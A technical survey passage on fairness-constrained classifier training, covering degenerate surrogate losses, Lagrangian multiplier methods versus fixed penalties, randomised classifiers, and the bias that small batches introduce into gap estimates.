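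Take one feature φ_j in the last layer that is never negative, such as a yes-or-no indicator or the output of a ReLU, and call its weight w_j. Suppose φ_j is larger on average among A's negatives than among B's, by an amount d. Now lower w_j indefinitely. Everyone with a positive value of φ_j gets an ever lower score, with three effects:

- The loss on positives rises. If a share p of the data is positive and φ_j averages m among positives, the average loss rises by at most p·m for each unit.
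- The loss on negatives falls or stays the same, because a low score is correct for them.
- The fairness term falls by λ·d for each unit, since A's average score drops faster than B's.

The objective therefore goes to minus infinity whenever λ exceeds

λ* = p·m / (slope·d),

where the slope is that of h at the far left, which is 1 for the linear surrogate. Bendekgey and Sudderth call this degeneracy.

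Suppose φ_j averages 0.4 among positives, half the data are positive, and d is 0.2. The threshold for λ is then 0.5 × 0.4 / (1 × 0.2) = 1. With λ = 1.5, lowering w_j by 1,000 raises the loss by at most 200 and lowers the fairness term by 300, so the objective falls by at least 100, and it keeps falling without limit as w_j decreases. With λ = 0.5, the loss eventually rises faster than the fairness term falls, so lowering w_j can't drive the objective to minus infinity.

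Conversely, if φ_j is larger among B's negatives and the slope at the far right is not 0, training can raise w_j indefinitely. Raising w_j increases the loss on negatives, so the threshold has the share of negatives and their average φ_j in the numerator. In the paper's *Supplement*, Bendekgey and Sudderth extend the results to features that can be negative.

This doesn't necessarily make the model fairer. If only a few people have a positive φ_j, the objective can go to minus infinity while everyone else's prediction stays the same. A penalty on weight size keeps w_j finite, but w_j can still grow large enough to ruin the predictions.

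Damage can also appear before the threshold is applied. Bendekgey and Sudderth trained logistic regression for demographic parity on a small synthetic dataset, where the linear surrogate reached a gap of 0.03 with an accuracy of 0.74. They then added one positive from group B with both features equal to 1,000. The unconstrained model already classified this point correctly, so adding it did not change the model. Accuracy at the same gap fell to 0.53 with the linear surrogate, while accuracy with the log-sigmoid sum stayed at 0.74.

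Degeneracy is also a problem for SearchFair, the binary search over λ for convex models. SearchFair requires some λ at which the gap has changed sign, and there may be no such λ if the objective degenerates first.

### Why networks are more exposed

Logistic regression has to use the features in the data, so its threshold is fixed, but a network learns its features and can learn one with a low threshold. The threshold is low when φ_j is active for many of A's negatives and for few positives. Making φ_j larger doesn't lower it, because this multiplies m and d by the same factor. If φ_j's average among positives falls from 0.4 to 0.04 while d stays at 0.2, the threshold falls from 1 to 0.1. If φ_j is 0 for every positive, the threshold is 0, so any λ above 0 is enough.

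In *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar limit by a different argument. They analyse a model that can be any function of the features, and find that the objective can have no finite minimum once λ is too large. Their definition of equal opportunity conditions on y = 1, but the calculation is easy to adapt to false positives.

Let q be the chance that a person with features x is positive. Let c be the share of A's negatives who have those features minus the share of B's negatives who do, divided by the share of the whole population who do. With the logistic loss and the linear surrogate, the part of the objective that concerns these people is

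q·log(1 + e^(−r)) + (1 − q)·log(1 + e^r) + λ·c·r.

Setting the objective's derivative with respect to r to 0 gives σ(r) = q − λc. The best model lowers the predicted probability by λc where A's negatives are over-represented and raises it where B's are. If q − λc is below 0, no score r satisfies the equation, and the objective decreases without bound as r goes to minus infinity.

This result is more favourable to the linear surrogate than the degeneracy theorems are. As long as q − λc stays between 0 and 1 for everyone, the model predicts a positive exactly when q − λc is above one half, which is also the rule that minimises half the overall error rate plus λ times the true gap. Song and colleagues prove more generally that, for convex surrogates, whether the minimum gives the right decisions depends on the slopes at the threshold. The slopes at the extremes determine whether a minimum exists.

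But the range of safe λ shrinks as prediction gets easier. When someone is almost certainly negative, q is close to 0, so a small λ is enough to push q − λc below 0. Large networks are mostly used on images and text because they can classify many cases there with near certainty, so the linear surrogate suits them poorly.

### Surrogates that resist degeneracy

The ReLU and the log-sigmoid are flat at the far left, so driving A's negatives to extremely low scores gains nothing. The only other way to exploit the fairness term is to give B's negatives extremely high scores, which are wrong predictions and raise the prediction loss. Bendekgey and Sudderth prove that for any surrogate with this shape, the threshold is at least the fraction of the data that is B's negatives, divided by the surrogate's slope at the far right. If B's negatives are 30% of the data and the slope is 1, the threshold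 is at least 0.3, whatever features the network learns.

For the log-sigmoid difference there is a simpler way to see this. The function log(1 + e^r) is exactly the logistic loss of a negative case, so the fairness term only changes how much weight each negative carries:

- every positive has weight 1
- a negative in group A has weight 1 + λ/(A's negatives as a share of the data)
- a negative in group B has weight 1 − λ/(B's negatives as a share of the data).

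In the worked example, 100 of the 400 people are negatives in group A and 150 are negatives in group B, which are shares of 0.25 and 0.375. With λ = 0.1, their weights are 1.4 and about 0.73. Mistakes on A's negatives count more, so the model makes fewer of them. At λ = 0.375, B's negatives have zero weight, and above that their weight is negative, so misclassifying them lowers the objective. For λ up to 0.375, this is ordinary training on reweighted data, which any neural network software can do, and for logistic regression the objective is convex.

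The log-sigmoid sum rules out degeneracy completely. It starts by rewriting the true gap as a sum:

FPR gap = (share of A's negatives predicted positive) + (share of B's negatives predicted negative) − 1.

It then replaces the first count with log(1 + e^r) and the second with log(1 + e^(−r)). Neither function is ever negative, so the fairness term cannot go to minus infinity. Each function divided by log 2 is also at least as large as the count it replaces, which gives an upper bound on the gap. The sigmoid stays between 0 and 1, and because 2σ(r) is never below the step function, the true gap is at most twice the surrogate gap plus 1.

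These bounds are weak. Suppose the scores of negatives have the same distribution in both groups, so the true gap is 0. For any score, log(1 + e^r) + log(1 + e^(−r)) is at least 2 log 2, so the log-sigmoid bound is at least 1. The sigmoid bound is exactly 1. Neither is informative, because a gap between two error rates cannot exceed 1. For the sigmoid to guarantee a gap of at most 0.05, the surrogate gap would have to be −0.475 or lower, so the model would have to score B's negatives far higher than A's. An upper bound on a signed gap also does not rule out a large gap in the other direction. The practical reason to use these surrogates is that they cannot degenerate.

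### Tests on five datasets

Bendekgey and Sudderth tested the surrogates on two tabular datasets and three image or text datasets, without giving any model the protected attribute as an input.

| Dataset | Prediction | Model | Criteria | What degenerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census) | income above $50,000 | logistic regression | demographic parity, equal FNR | linear |
| COMPAS | reoffending within two years | logistic regression | demographic parity, equal FPR | ReLU difference |
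| CelebA (celebrity photographs) | smiling | image network trained from scratch | demographic parity, equal FNR | linear, almost immediately |
| Faces of the World | smiling | the same type of network, pre-trained on CelebA | demographic parity | linear, less severely |
| Yelp reviews | at least four stars | BERT, a pre-trained language model | demographic parity | linear, less severely |

The group was race for COMPAS and sex or gender for the others. For Yelp, the group was guessed from the reviewer's first name.

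The theory predicted the failures on tabular data well. For demographic parity on Adult, the feature with the lowest threshold was an indicator for working in protective services, with λ* of about 0.066. Above that value, the model's log-likelihood (the average loss with its sign reversed) collapsed. Accuracy hardly fell, because only 4% of the people had that occupation, so anyone who monitored only accuracy and the fairness gap could have missed the problem. On COMPAS, the ReLU difference also degenerated close to the predicted λ.

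The worst failure was on CelebA, with 162,770 training images. The linear surrogate degenerated almost at once, and its log-likelihood was about 1,000 times worse than its competitors'. Their average losses were a few tenths, so its loss was in the hundreds. At a loss of 300 on one image, the network assigns the correct answer a probability of e^(−300). Bendekgey and Sudderth read the result as confirmation that networks can learn features that cause degeneracy. The calculation with q and c suggests that it happened so quickly because many of these faces are easy to classify.

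The pre-trained networks failed less badly. Bendekgey and Sudderth conjecture that pre-training stops a network from learning to optimise fairness with no regard for prediction. This is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of pre-training. The Faces of the World network also had its first two layers frozen, and its training set had only 6,171 images. A test on CelebA with and without pre-training would be more informative.

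The log-sigmoid difference did not degenerate in any of the experiments, even though it has the same slopes at the extremes as the ReLU difference. Bendekgey and Sudderth credit its smoothness. In additional tests on tabular data, the surrogates with kinks took about ten times as long to converge. Two other surrogates were also stable, but the log-sigmoid sum gave worse log-likelihoods, perhaps because it penalises confident scores, and the sigmoid was slightly less accurate on the large datasets, perhaps because it adds local minima.

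Two older methods did poorly. Reweighting the data so that group and label are independent often reduced the gap only marginally. Its weights are set before training, whereas those of the log-sigmoid difference depend on a λ chosen by looking at the trained model. SearchFair with a kernel classifier kept its convexity guarantee on Faces of the World but lost a lot of accuracy.

These results favour the log-sigmoid difference as a surrogate for networks, despite its lack of a bound, but the evidence is fairly limited. Each dataset had a single train-test split, CelebA was the only network experiment with an error-rate criterion, and no experiment constrained both error rates at once. Full separation needs a second fairness term for the false negative rate, with its own λ. A grid search over both λ values takes much more compute, which is one reason to use methods that update λ during training.

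### Collapse without minus infinity

Squaring the difference in average scores, or taking its absolute value, keeps it from going below 0. This rules out degeneracy in the sense above, but it doesn't make average scores a good surrogate. Troxell and colleagues penalised the squared difference between the groups' average scores on 2,102 applications for US small-business loans. Small increases in λ often led the model to predict that every business would default, or that none would. Other forms of the penalty behaved the same way. A model that gives everyone the same score has a penalty of exactly 0, so a large enough λ favours this solution.

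Their own proposal is a "fairness layer" at the end of the network. For each batch of cases, it finds the closest set of outputs whose group averages differ by at most ε, and training takes gradients through this step. The layer strictly enforces this limit, but error rates can still differ widely when the averages match, as they did for logistic regression. Applying the layer to separation would also require the true labels, which are unavailable when the model is in use.

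### Making the sigmoid steeper

A surrogate can approximate an error rate more closely if it is shaped more like a step. The ordinary sigmoid rises too gradually. If every negative in group A has a score of 0.1 and every negative in group B has a score of −0.1, the false positive rates are 1 and 0, but the surrogate gap is only 0.05. Multiplying the scores by 50 inside the sigmoid raises the surrogate gap to 0.99.

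Yao, Zhou and colleagues studied this scaled sigmoid, σ(αr), for demographic parity in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023). They were concerned that people far from the decision boundary can dominate an average of raw scores, though they have little effect on a bounded surrogate. In logistic regression, such people made up 7.6% of the Adult data and 5.1% of COMPAS, and the model predicted almost all of them positive. In experiments with linear classifiers, the scaled sigmoid gave smaller and more stable gaps than the unbounded surrogates.

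A steeper sigmoid has a weaker gradient away from the threshold. At a score of 0.5, the ordinary sigmoid has a slope of 0.24, but with α = 50 the slope is less than a billionth. Only people very close to the threshold then affect the fairness term's gradient, so the term does almost nothing to correct the score of someone who is clearly on the wrong side. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) also replaces step functions with sigmoids during training on COMPAS, and *APFEx* (2025) considers the hyperbolic tangent and a straight ramp from 0 to 1.

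Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025) smooth such a ramp in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*. They start from min(max(0, r + ½), 1) and replace each max(0, t) with ½(t + √(t² + μ)), which stays close to the original when μ is small. They also scale the scores, and they constrain the result to stay within a stated limit instead of adding it to the loss.

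Their guarantee concerns demographic parity on the training data. If the surrogate is within γ of 0 or 1 for every person and the surrogate gap is at most ε, the theorem bounds the true gap by ε + γ. This bound is slightly too small. Suppose the surrogate is 0.9 for everyone in group A and 0.1 for everyone in group B. Then γ is 0.1 and the surrogate gap is 0.8, so the bound is 0.9, but the true gap is 1. The correct bound is ε + 2γ, because the two groups' averages can each be off by γ in opposite directions. The result comes from an earlier theorem by Yao and colleagues, whose bound of ε/2 + γ also fails in this example.

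The corrected bound is still useful, and it also applies to separation, since the same argument works if the averages include only negatives or only positives. But the condition on γ is strict. With an ordinary sigmoid and γ = 0.05, every score has to be at least 2.94 from the threshold. With α = 50, a distance of 0.06 is enough. The constraint doesn't keep scores out of this zone around the threshold, so this condition, like the one Donini and colleagues gave for the linear relaxation, can only be checked after training. A few scores inside the zone do little harm, because each changes the group's count by at most 0.5. The theorem is mainly useful for explaining why steeper surrogates work better.

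Experiments support this. Khatti and colleagues required the lower group's rate of positive predictions to be at least a chosen fraction of the higher group's. They used a network with two hidden layers on Adult and a linear model on data about law students. Without scaling, the smoothed ramp came close to the requested fraction, but the sigmoid fell far short. With α = 50, both matched it closely, and the steeper functions were no harder to train with. These results are for the training data, but Khatti and colleagues report similar ones for test data. On Adult, a training run on a laptop averaged 380 minutes with the smoothed ramp and 217 with the sigmoid.

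Even with an accurate surrogate, the trained model may not be useful. With the fraction set to 0.8, the network's accuracy on Adult fell from 81.4% to 75.7% when Khatti and colleagues added a second constraint, which they call equal impact. The network met both constraints by predicting that almost nobody earns more than $50,000. Predicting this for everyone would be 75.6% accurate, and the network's accuracy for men and for women was also within 0.2 points of that rule's.

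## How does constrained training differ from adding a penalty?

Once a surrogate gives the gap a useful gradient, the gap can be either penalized or constrained during training. A penalty adds the gap to the loss with a fixed weight, without limiting how large the gap can be. Constrained training fixes a tolerance and adjusts the weight until the gap is within it. Under mild conditions, logistic regression with convex surrogates has some fixed weight that gives the same model as the constraint, so the choice is mostly a matter of convenience. Such a weight may not exist for a neural network.

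### A weight that moves

Suppose group A has the higher false positive rate, so only one side of the constraint matters. A penalty method picks λ in advance and minimises loss(θ) + λ·Δ(θ). Constrained training usually starts at λ = 0 and alternates two steps:

- λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ·(Δ(θ) − ε))
- θ ← θ − η_θ·∇(loss(θ) + λ·Δ(θ))

Here η_λ and η_θ are step sizes, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. With ε = 0.05 and η_λ = 0.1, a gap of 0.25 raises λ by 0.02, and a gap of 0.01 lowers it by 0.004. The second step is ordinary training on a penalised loss. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position* that a fixed penalty is the special case where η_λ is 0, since λ then never changes. Full separation between two groups requires four multipliers, one for each constraint.

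The same updates work with large networks. In *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning*, Yaghini, Menart and colleagues (2025) used them to train an image network on celebrity photographs, adding noise to protect the privacy of the training data. They prove convergence only to an approximate stationary point, where small steps bring little improvement.

The updates tend to oscillate. λ rises while the gap exceeds ε, so it peaks when the gap first falls to ε. The θ steps then push the gap well below ε while λ slowly declines, until λ is too low and the gap grows again. In a convex problem, averaging the parameters over many steps still gives a good solution, but averaging the parameters of two different neural networks can give a bad solution, as the example of the swapped hidden units showed.

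### A model that no penalty selects

Suppose only three classifiers are available and the tolerance is 0.10. The last three columns give error + λ·gap for three penalty weights.

| Classifier | Error | Gap | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

A violates the constraint, and B has a lower error than C, so B is the best single model under the constraint. But B beats A only if λ is above 0.6 and beats C only if λ is below 0.2, so no λ makes the penalty method select B. As λ increases, the method switches from A to C at λ = 0.4.

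In a plot of error against gap, the straight line from A to C passes through an error of 0.14 at a gap of 0.10. B lies above that line, so no weighted sum of error and gap is minimized at B. In a convex problem, the tradeoff curve never rises above a straight line between two of its points, so a suitable weight exists.

Adjusting the multiplier λ between rounds doesn't give us B either if we retrain fully at each value. Suppose η_λ = 3, so that a gap of 0.20 raises λ by 0.3 and a gap of 0 lowers it by 0.3. Training gives A at λ = 0, A again at 0.3, and C at 0.6. λ then falls back to 0.3, training gives A again, and the cycle repeats. Whichever round we stop at, we get either A, which violates the constraint, or C, which has a needlessly high error.

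However, the sequence as a whole is useful because in the long run it is half A and half C. A randomised classifier that picks one of the two with equal probability for each prediction has an error of 0.14 and a gap of 0.10, so it meets the constraint and beats B. Many constrained methods for networks return a randomised classifier because the oscillation already contains the right mixture.

Mixing two models averages their signed gaps. C has no gap, so the mixture's gap is half of A's. If two models have gaps of 0.20 in opposite directions, an even mix has no gap, even though every prediction comes from a model that violates separation.

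The example also depends on what the penalty measures. Suppose we penalise only the excess over the tolerance and minimise error + λ·max(0, gap − 0.10). The values are now 0.10 + 0.10λ for A, 0.16 for B and 0.18 for C, so any λ above 0.6 selects B. Ramirez and colleagues accept such penalties as a proper method for constrained problems and criticise only fixed weights on the gap itself. But Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, object that these penalties suit ordinary network training poorly, because checking whether the gap exceeds the tolerance takes a pass over the whole dataset, while each training step uses only a small batch.

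### Damping the oscillation

Unlike the classifiers in the three-classifier example, real networks can change gradually, which gives gradient methods another option. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this by minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. The cosine falls as x grows, so the solution is the largest x the constraint allows, which is x = 0.524 for ε = 0.5. With a fixed penalty, the objective cos x + λ sin x curves downwards everywhere, so its minimum is at one end of the range. Any λ below 1 gives π/2, which violates the constraint, and any λ above 1 gives 0.

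The plain alternating updates also failed on this problem. Depending on ε, they either oscillated around the solution or got stuck at one end. Ramirez and colleagues then damped the multiplier by making it respond to changes in the violation as well as its size, so λ starts to fall while the gap is still shrinking. With enough damping, the updates reached the solution at every tolerance tested, though damping adds another setting to tune. Damped updates are equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method. They work because small gradient steps can keep x at a point that doesn't minimise the Lagrangian, whereas full retraining at each λ would still jump between the ends.

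### FNNC

Padala and Gujar applied the plain updates to equalised odds in their method FNNC. The loss is

cross-entropy + λ·(average over batches of (false positive term + false negative term) − ε),

where cross-entropy is another name for the logistic loss. At every iteration, the method takes one gradient step to lower this loss in θ and another to raise it in λ. The networks had two hidden layers, with between 50 and 500 units each. Batches contained 500 or 1,000 people, because a gap between groups means little in a small batch.

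Padala and Gujar write that the method needs no surrogate, but both terms use predicted probabilities instead of counts, which amounts to the sigmoid surrogate. The terms also have the wrong denominators. The false positive term sums the predicted probabilities over each group's negatives, then divides by the size of the whole group instead of the number of negatives. In the worked example at the start, separation held exactly when group B had group A's error rates. With counts in place of probabilities, the false positive term for that case is |20/200 − 30/200| = 0.05 and the false negative term is |20/200 − 10/200| = 0.05. The formula therefore gives a total gap of 0.10 when the true gap is zero. The first covariance constraint for logistic regression had the same fault.

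Averaging over batches also introduces distortion, because each batch contributes the absolute value of its gap. Two batches with gaps of 0.05 in opposite directions average 0.05, although together they show almost no gap. The effect is larger in small batches, where the gaps are noisier.

On the Adult census data, Padala and Gujar report false positive rates of 0.123 for women and 0.113 for men, false negative rates of 0.080 and 0.081, and an accuracy of 85%. These figures can't all be right. A group's overall error rate lies between its false positive and false negative rates, so the error could be at most 12.3% and the accuracy at least 87.7%. If the rates were instead calculated by dividing by group size, as in the loss, they would add up to an error of about 20%, which doesn't match an accuracy of 85% either.

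FNNC did better than the reductions method described next on COMPAS and worse on Adult. Padala and Gujar took the other methods' figures from the original papers instead of rerunning the methods, so differences in data preparation could explain some of the gap. Their experiments are reasonable evidence that a small network can train with a multiplier, but not that it reaches separation with less loss of accuracy than other models.

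### Reductions

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) aims for the randomised classifier from the start. It treats training as a game in which one player chooses the classifier to minimise the Lagrangian and the other chooses the multipliers to maximise it. Allowing mixtures of classifiers guarantees a stable outcome, which a single classifier may not give, as the cycle between A and C showed. This is because the error and gaps of a mixture are averages over its classifiers, so the Lagrangian is linear in the mixing probabilities.

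For any fixed multipliers, the best classifier is the solution to a cost-sensitive classification problem, an ordinary classification problem in which different mistakes have different costs. Agarwal and colleagues compare each group's error rates with the overall rates. In the worked example, the false positive rate is 0.20 in group A and 0.14 overall. Suppose the multiplier on this excess is 0.1 and all the others are 0. Group A's negatives are 0.25 of the data, and all negatives are 0.625. A false positive normally costs 1. Its cost is now

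- 1 + 0.1/0.25 − 0.1/0.625 = 1.24 in group A
- 1 − 0.1/0.625 = 0.84 in group B.

Any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples can use these costs, and it needs to know nothing about fairness. The full method repeats four steps:

1. Compute the multipliers from the violations so far. Each is proportional to the exponential of its constraint's running total, and their sum stays below a cap M.
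2. Train a classifier on the resulting costs.
3. Add each constraint's violation, times a step size, to its running total.
4. Form the even mixture of all the classifiers so far, and stop if neither player could gain more than ν by changing its choice.

The mixture's training error is then within 2ν of the best that any mixture can achieve under the constraints, and no constraint is exceeded by more than (1 + 2ν)/M. On new data, sampling error adds to these bounds. The bounds hold for any family of classifiers, including neural networks, and the constraints use actual error rates instead of surrogates.

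The guarantee assumes a perfect training oracle, meaning that step 2 always finds the classifier with the lowest total cost in the family. No standard method for training a network is sure to do this. Logistic regression doesn't strictly do it either, since it minimises the logistic loss rather than the cost of its mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues ran their experiments with logistic regression and boosted decision trees, so their results provide no direct evidence about networks.

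The number of rounds is also a concern, because each one trains a new model. For equalised odds with k groups, the method needs at most 16M²·log(4k + 1)/ν² rounds. For two groups, M = 10 and ν = 0.1, the limit is about 350,000 rounds, and even that many rounds guarantee the constraints only to within 0.12. The check in step 4 can end training much sooner than this worst case, but even a few dozen rounds would take a lot of compute for a large network.

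In tests on four datasets, the method generally matched or beat the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues. Post-processing removed the gaps almost completely but sometimes had a higher error at a similar gap. Agarwal and colleagues also tried a simpler version that returns a single model. It trains once for each point on a grid of fixed multipliers and picks the best result. This is effectively a fixed-penalty method, so it could never select B in the three-classifier example. It sometimes missed the smallest gaps on the training data but did almost as well as the randomised classifier on test data, so the dents that penalties can't reach were apparently not important on these datasets. For equalised odds, the grid has two dimensions with two groups and six with four groups. Agarwal and colleagues considered the six-dimensional grid too computationally demanding.

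Because the constraint compares each group's rate with the overall rate, two groups can differ by more than the bound set in software. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, warns that in the AIF360 toolkit the difference can reach twice the bound the user enters. The maximum difference is exactly twice the bound when both groups have the same number of relevant cases. With 100 negatives in one group and 150 in the other, the false positive rates can differ by up to 1.67 times the bound.

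### True rates for the multipliers, a surrogate for the model

In FNNC, both updates use the surrogate gap, so λ stops rising when the surrogate is within the tolerance, whatever the true error rates are. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this, but only by assuming an oracle that can minimise true errors. Cotter and colleagues noticed that only the θ update requires a useful gradient, and therefore the surrogate. The λ update can use the true gap, because it requires only the gap's value, which we can get by counting errors.

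The proxy-Lagrangian method therefore uses a surrogate to update θ and the true rates to update λ. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05, the surrogate gap is 0.15 and the true gap is 0.04. A multiplier updated with the surrogate gap would keep rising and push the model further than necessary, while the proxy-Lagrangian multiplier would fall because the true gap is within the tolerance. The surrogate still determines which direction θ moves, so a bad surrogate can make the constraint hard to satisfy.

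The usual theory of the game doesn't apply because the two updates are no longer based on the same function. Cotter and colleagues therefore use a stricter rule for updating the multipliers. They prove that, with a near-perfect oracle for θ, the resulting mixture approximately satisfies the constraints on the true training rates, and its loss is nearly as low as that of the best model satisfying the surrogate constraints. The guarantee on the loss is weaker than the one on the constraints, since the surrogate constraints may rule out many good models.

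Surrogate constraints for separation may rule out every model. The proof requires each surrogate violation to be at least as large as the true one. The hinge, a common choice, ensures this by replacing the count of positive predictions with max(0, 1 + r) and the count of negative ones with max(0, 1 − r), where r is the score. These two functions add up to at least 2. When both sides of a gap constraint use them, the two surrogate violations add up to at least 2 − 2ε, so no model can bring both to 0. The guarantee about the loss is then vacuous. The bound on the true gap is also no longer proven, because its proof relies on some model meeting the surrogate constraints with room to spare. A steep ramp that levels off at 1 avoids the problem if few people have scores near the threshold.

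Cotter and colleagues call the oracle assumption unrealistic. In practice, they use ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which has no guarantee for a network, and save models at intervals during training. They then solve a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly, to find the mixing probabilities that minimise the average error while keeping the average gaps within the tolerance. If the saved models were A, B and C, the solution would give A and C a probability of one half each.

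This step also keeps the mixture small, with at most one more model than the number of constraints exactly at their limit. For separation between two groups, three models are enough, because neither gap can be at its upper and lower limits at once.

Cotter and colleagues trained linear models on the Adult dataset to give every group a true positive rate of at least 95% of the overall rate. Without constraints, the test error was 14.2%, and the true positive rate for Black people was 82% of the overall rate. Using the hinge for both updates overshot the target, raising this ratio to 111% and the error to 15.5%. The proxy-Lagrangian reached a ratio of 94.9% with the error still at 14.2%. Both constrained results are for mixtures of three models.

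### Are randomised classifiers necessary in practice?

Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, repeated the comparison on COMPAS, training a neural network with 10 hidden units on 4,320 examples. Reoffending was the positive class. The constraints allowed the true positive rate of each race and sex to exceed the overall rate by at most 0.05. The excess in the table is the largest amount by which any group went over this limit, so a negative value means that every group met it.

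| λ responds to | Model used | Test error | Excess, training | Excess, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no constraint) | single | 0.311 | 0.115 | 0.108 |
| Hinge surrogate | last | 0.323 | 0.128 | 0.100 |
| Hinge surrogate | small mixture | 0.368 | 0.000 | 0.028 |
| True rates | last | 0.316 | 0.041 | 0.048 |
| True rates | small mixture | 0.317 | 0.000 | 0.011 |
| True rates, simpler update | best saved | 0.310 | −0.007 | −0.009 |

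The last model was a poor choice with either kind of multiplier. On the training data, the last model trained with the hinge exceeded the limit by more than the unconstrained network did. The error and the violations rose and fell throughout training, as the theory suggests they might, so the result depends on when training stops.

The bottom row is encouraging for anyone who wants a single network. It comes from a version of the method with a simpler multiplier update and no guarantee. Cotter and colleagues ranked the saved models by training error and by violation, then chose the model whose worse rank of the two was best. That model met the constraints on the test data with no increase in error. The test set had only 1,225 people, so differences of about 0.01 in error mean little, and the constraints covered only one error rate in one direction. But across seven datasets, the best saved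 model generally did about as well as the small mixture.

A randomised classifier takes more memory than a single model and is harder to test and debug. It can also treat two identical people differently, which Cotter and colleagues note may itself feel unfair. They advise using either the small mixture or the best saved model, and not using the surrogate for both updates.

Gencoglu (2020), in *Cyberbullying Detection with Fairness Constraints*, applied the method to something closer to full separation. He trained a small network to classify online messages while limiting how far each group's false positive and false negative rates could differ from the overall rates. One dataset had tweets in five languages, which would have required ten constraints. Because training converges less easily with more constraints, he used only four, on the highest and lowest rate of each kind. He also warned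 that very small tolerances can make the loss oscillate or produce a network that gives every message the same label. He kept the model from the epoch with the best validation F1 score, which measures detection performance but not differences in error rates between groups. When training oscillates, this rule may favour epochs that violate the constraints.

### Constraints or penalties?

Ramirez and colleagues argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable, because a penalty may be unable to reach the solution, its weight is hard to tune, and it obscures the original requirement.

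The first reason is mathematically correct, but it's unclear how often it matters for fairness. Agarwal and colleagues' grid search did nearly as well as their randomised classifier, in experiments that did not include neural networks. Plain multiplier updates can also miss the solution, so a penalty should be compared with a multiplier method that uses damping, a mixture of models or a careful choice among saved models.

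Constrained training was easier to tune than a penalty in an experiment by Ramirez and colleagues. They trained a linear classifier on 400 points, requiring an average predicted probability of at least 70% for one class, and tried the same 20 values as penalty weights and as step sizes for λ. None of the penalty weights came within a percentage point of the target. A weight of 1 gave 54%, and the next value, 2.15, gave 75% with an accuracy of 74%. Fifteen of the step sizes hit the target, with an accuracy of 84%. A wrong step size mostly affects how fast λ reaches the right value, whereas a wrong penalty weight changes the problem being solved.

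The successful runs all ended with λ between 1.83 and 1.86, and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a penalty weight that works, so the experiment is about how much searching a penalty requires. In another example, which required a network to use at most half of its weights, they needed seven training runs to find a suitable penalty. A multiplier made each run only about 2% slower. Seven runs are practical for a small model, but separation needs at least two penalty weights, and trying every combination of seven values for each takes 49 runs. Cotter and colleagues point out that penalty weights also interact, while a tolerance means the same thing however many other constraints there are.

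Accountability is a weaker reason to prefer multipliers, because a team that uses penalties can also state a tolerance, as Bendekgey and Sudderth did. Others can check a stated tolerance, while lowering a penalty weight can relax a requirement unnoticed because it looks like routine tuning. This is a reason to publish ε and the measured error rates, whichever method produced the model.

Penalties also have practical advantages, which Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge. They fit into any training pipeline, often give an acceptable result after moderate tuning, and suit cases where a smaller gap is desirable but no particular limit is justified. Multipliers can oscillate, and with small batches they respond to noisy estimates of the gap. For one error rate and two groups, a penalty with a short search is a reasonable choice. With both error rates, several groups and a fixed tolerance, the search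 takes enough computation that multipliers are the better starting point, provided that they respond to the true rates and that someone chooses among the saved models by both error and gap.

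## How do constrained training algorithms perform on census data?

Multiplier methods measure the separation gap during training. Counting errors over the whole dataset at every step takes a lot of computation, so they usually estimate the gap from a mini-batch, a small random sample of the training cases. Kliachkin and colleagues tested three algorithms designed for such noisy constraints on US census data. One cut the gap by about 30%, while another did not reduce it compared with ordinary training.

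### Why small batches are a problem for constraints

Every case in a batch helps estimate the average loss, but only a few help estimate a given group's error rate. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the data and a fifth of its members are positive. A batch of 128 then contains about 1.3 positives from that group on average. More than a quarter of batches contain none, so the group's true positive rate can't be computed from them. When a batch contains only one, the estimated rate is either 0 or 1.

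Noise in the loss tends to cancel over many steps because a batch's average loss is correct on average. The same is true of the signed gap if every batch contains some relevant cases from both groups, but not of the absolute gap, as the batch averages in FNNC showed. If both groups have a true positive rate of 0.8 and each batch contains ten positives from each, the absolute gap averages about 0.14, even though the true gap is zero. A method that responds to the absolute gap would keep correcting a model that already satisfies separation. Quadrupling the number of positives would only halve this bias, which is a good reason to treat |Δ| ≤ ε as two constraints, one in each direction.

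Taking the largest of several constraints also introduces bias. The noise in each one can average to zero while the largest is still biased upwards, as Choudhary, Facchinei and colleagues (2023) note in *Ghost Stochastic Approximation for Nonconvex Optimization with Expectation Constraints*. For smooth convex functions of the violation, Bosák, Kliachkin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning* that the bias is at most proportional to 1/B, where B is the batch size, and that it makes the constraint stricter. A model that satisfies the distorted constraint therefore satisfies the original one too, but the distortion may rule out models with a lower loss.

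A common remedy is to draw the same number of people from every group for each batch, as Kliachkin and colleagues did when estimating their constraints. Computing the loss on the same batches gives small groups too much weight. Reweighting would fix this, but Bosák and colleagues chose not to do it, even in an experiment where the largest group had 5.2 times as many people as the smallest.

Equal group sizes aren't enough for separation. If the group in the first example filled half of the batch, it would still supply only about 13 positives. With two groups, a better design would draw 32 cases from each combination of group and label.

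### A smoothed augmented Lagrangian

SSL-ALM, the stochastic smoothed and linearised augmented Lagrangian method, comes from Huang, Zhang and Alacaoglu (2025), in *Stochastic Smoothed Primal-Dual Algorithms for Nonconvex Optimization with Linear Inequality Constraints*. Write v for the gap minus the tolerance, so that the constraint is v ≤ 0. The method works with

loss(θ) + λ·(v + s) + (ρ/2)·(v + s)² + (μ/2)·‖θ − z‖².

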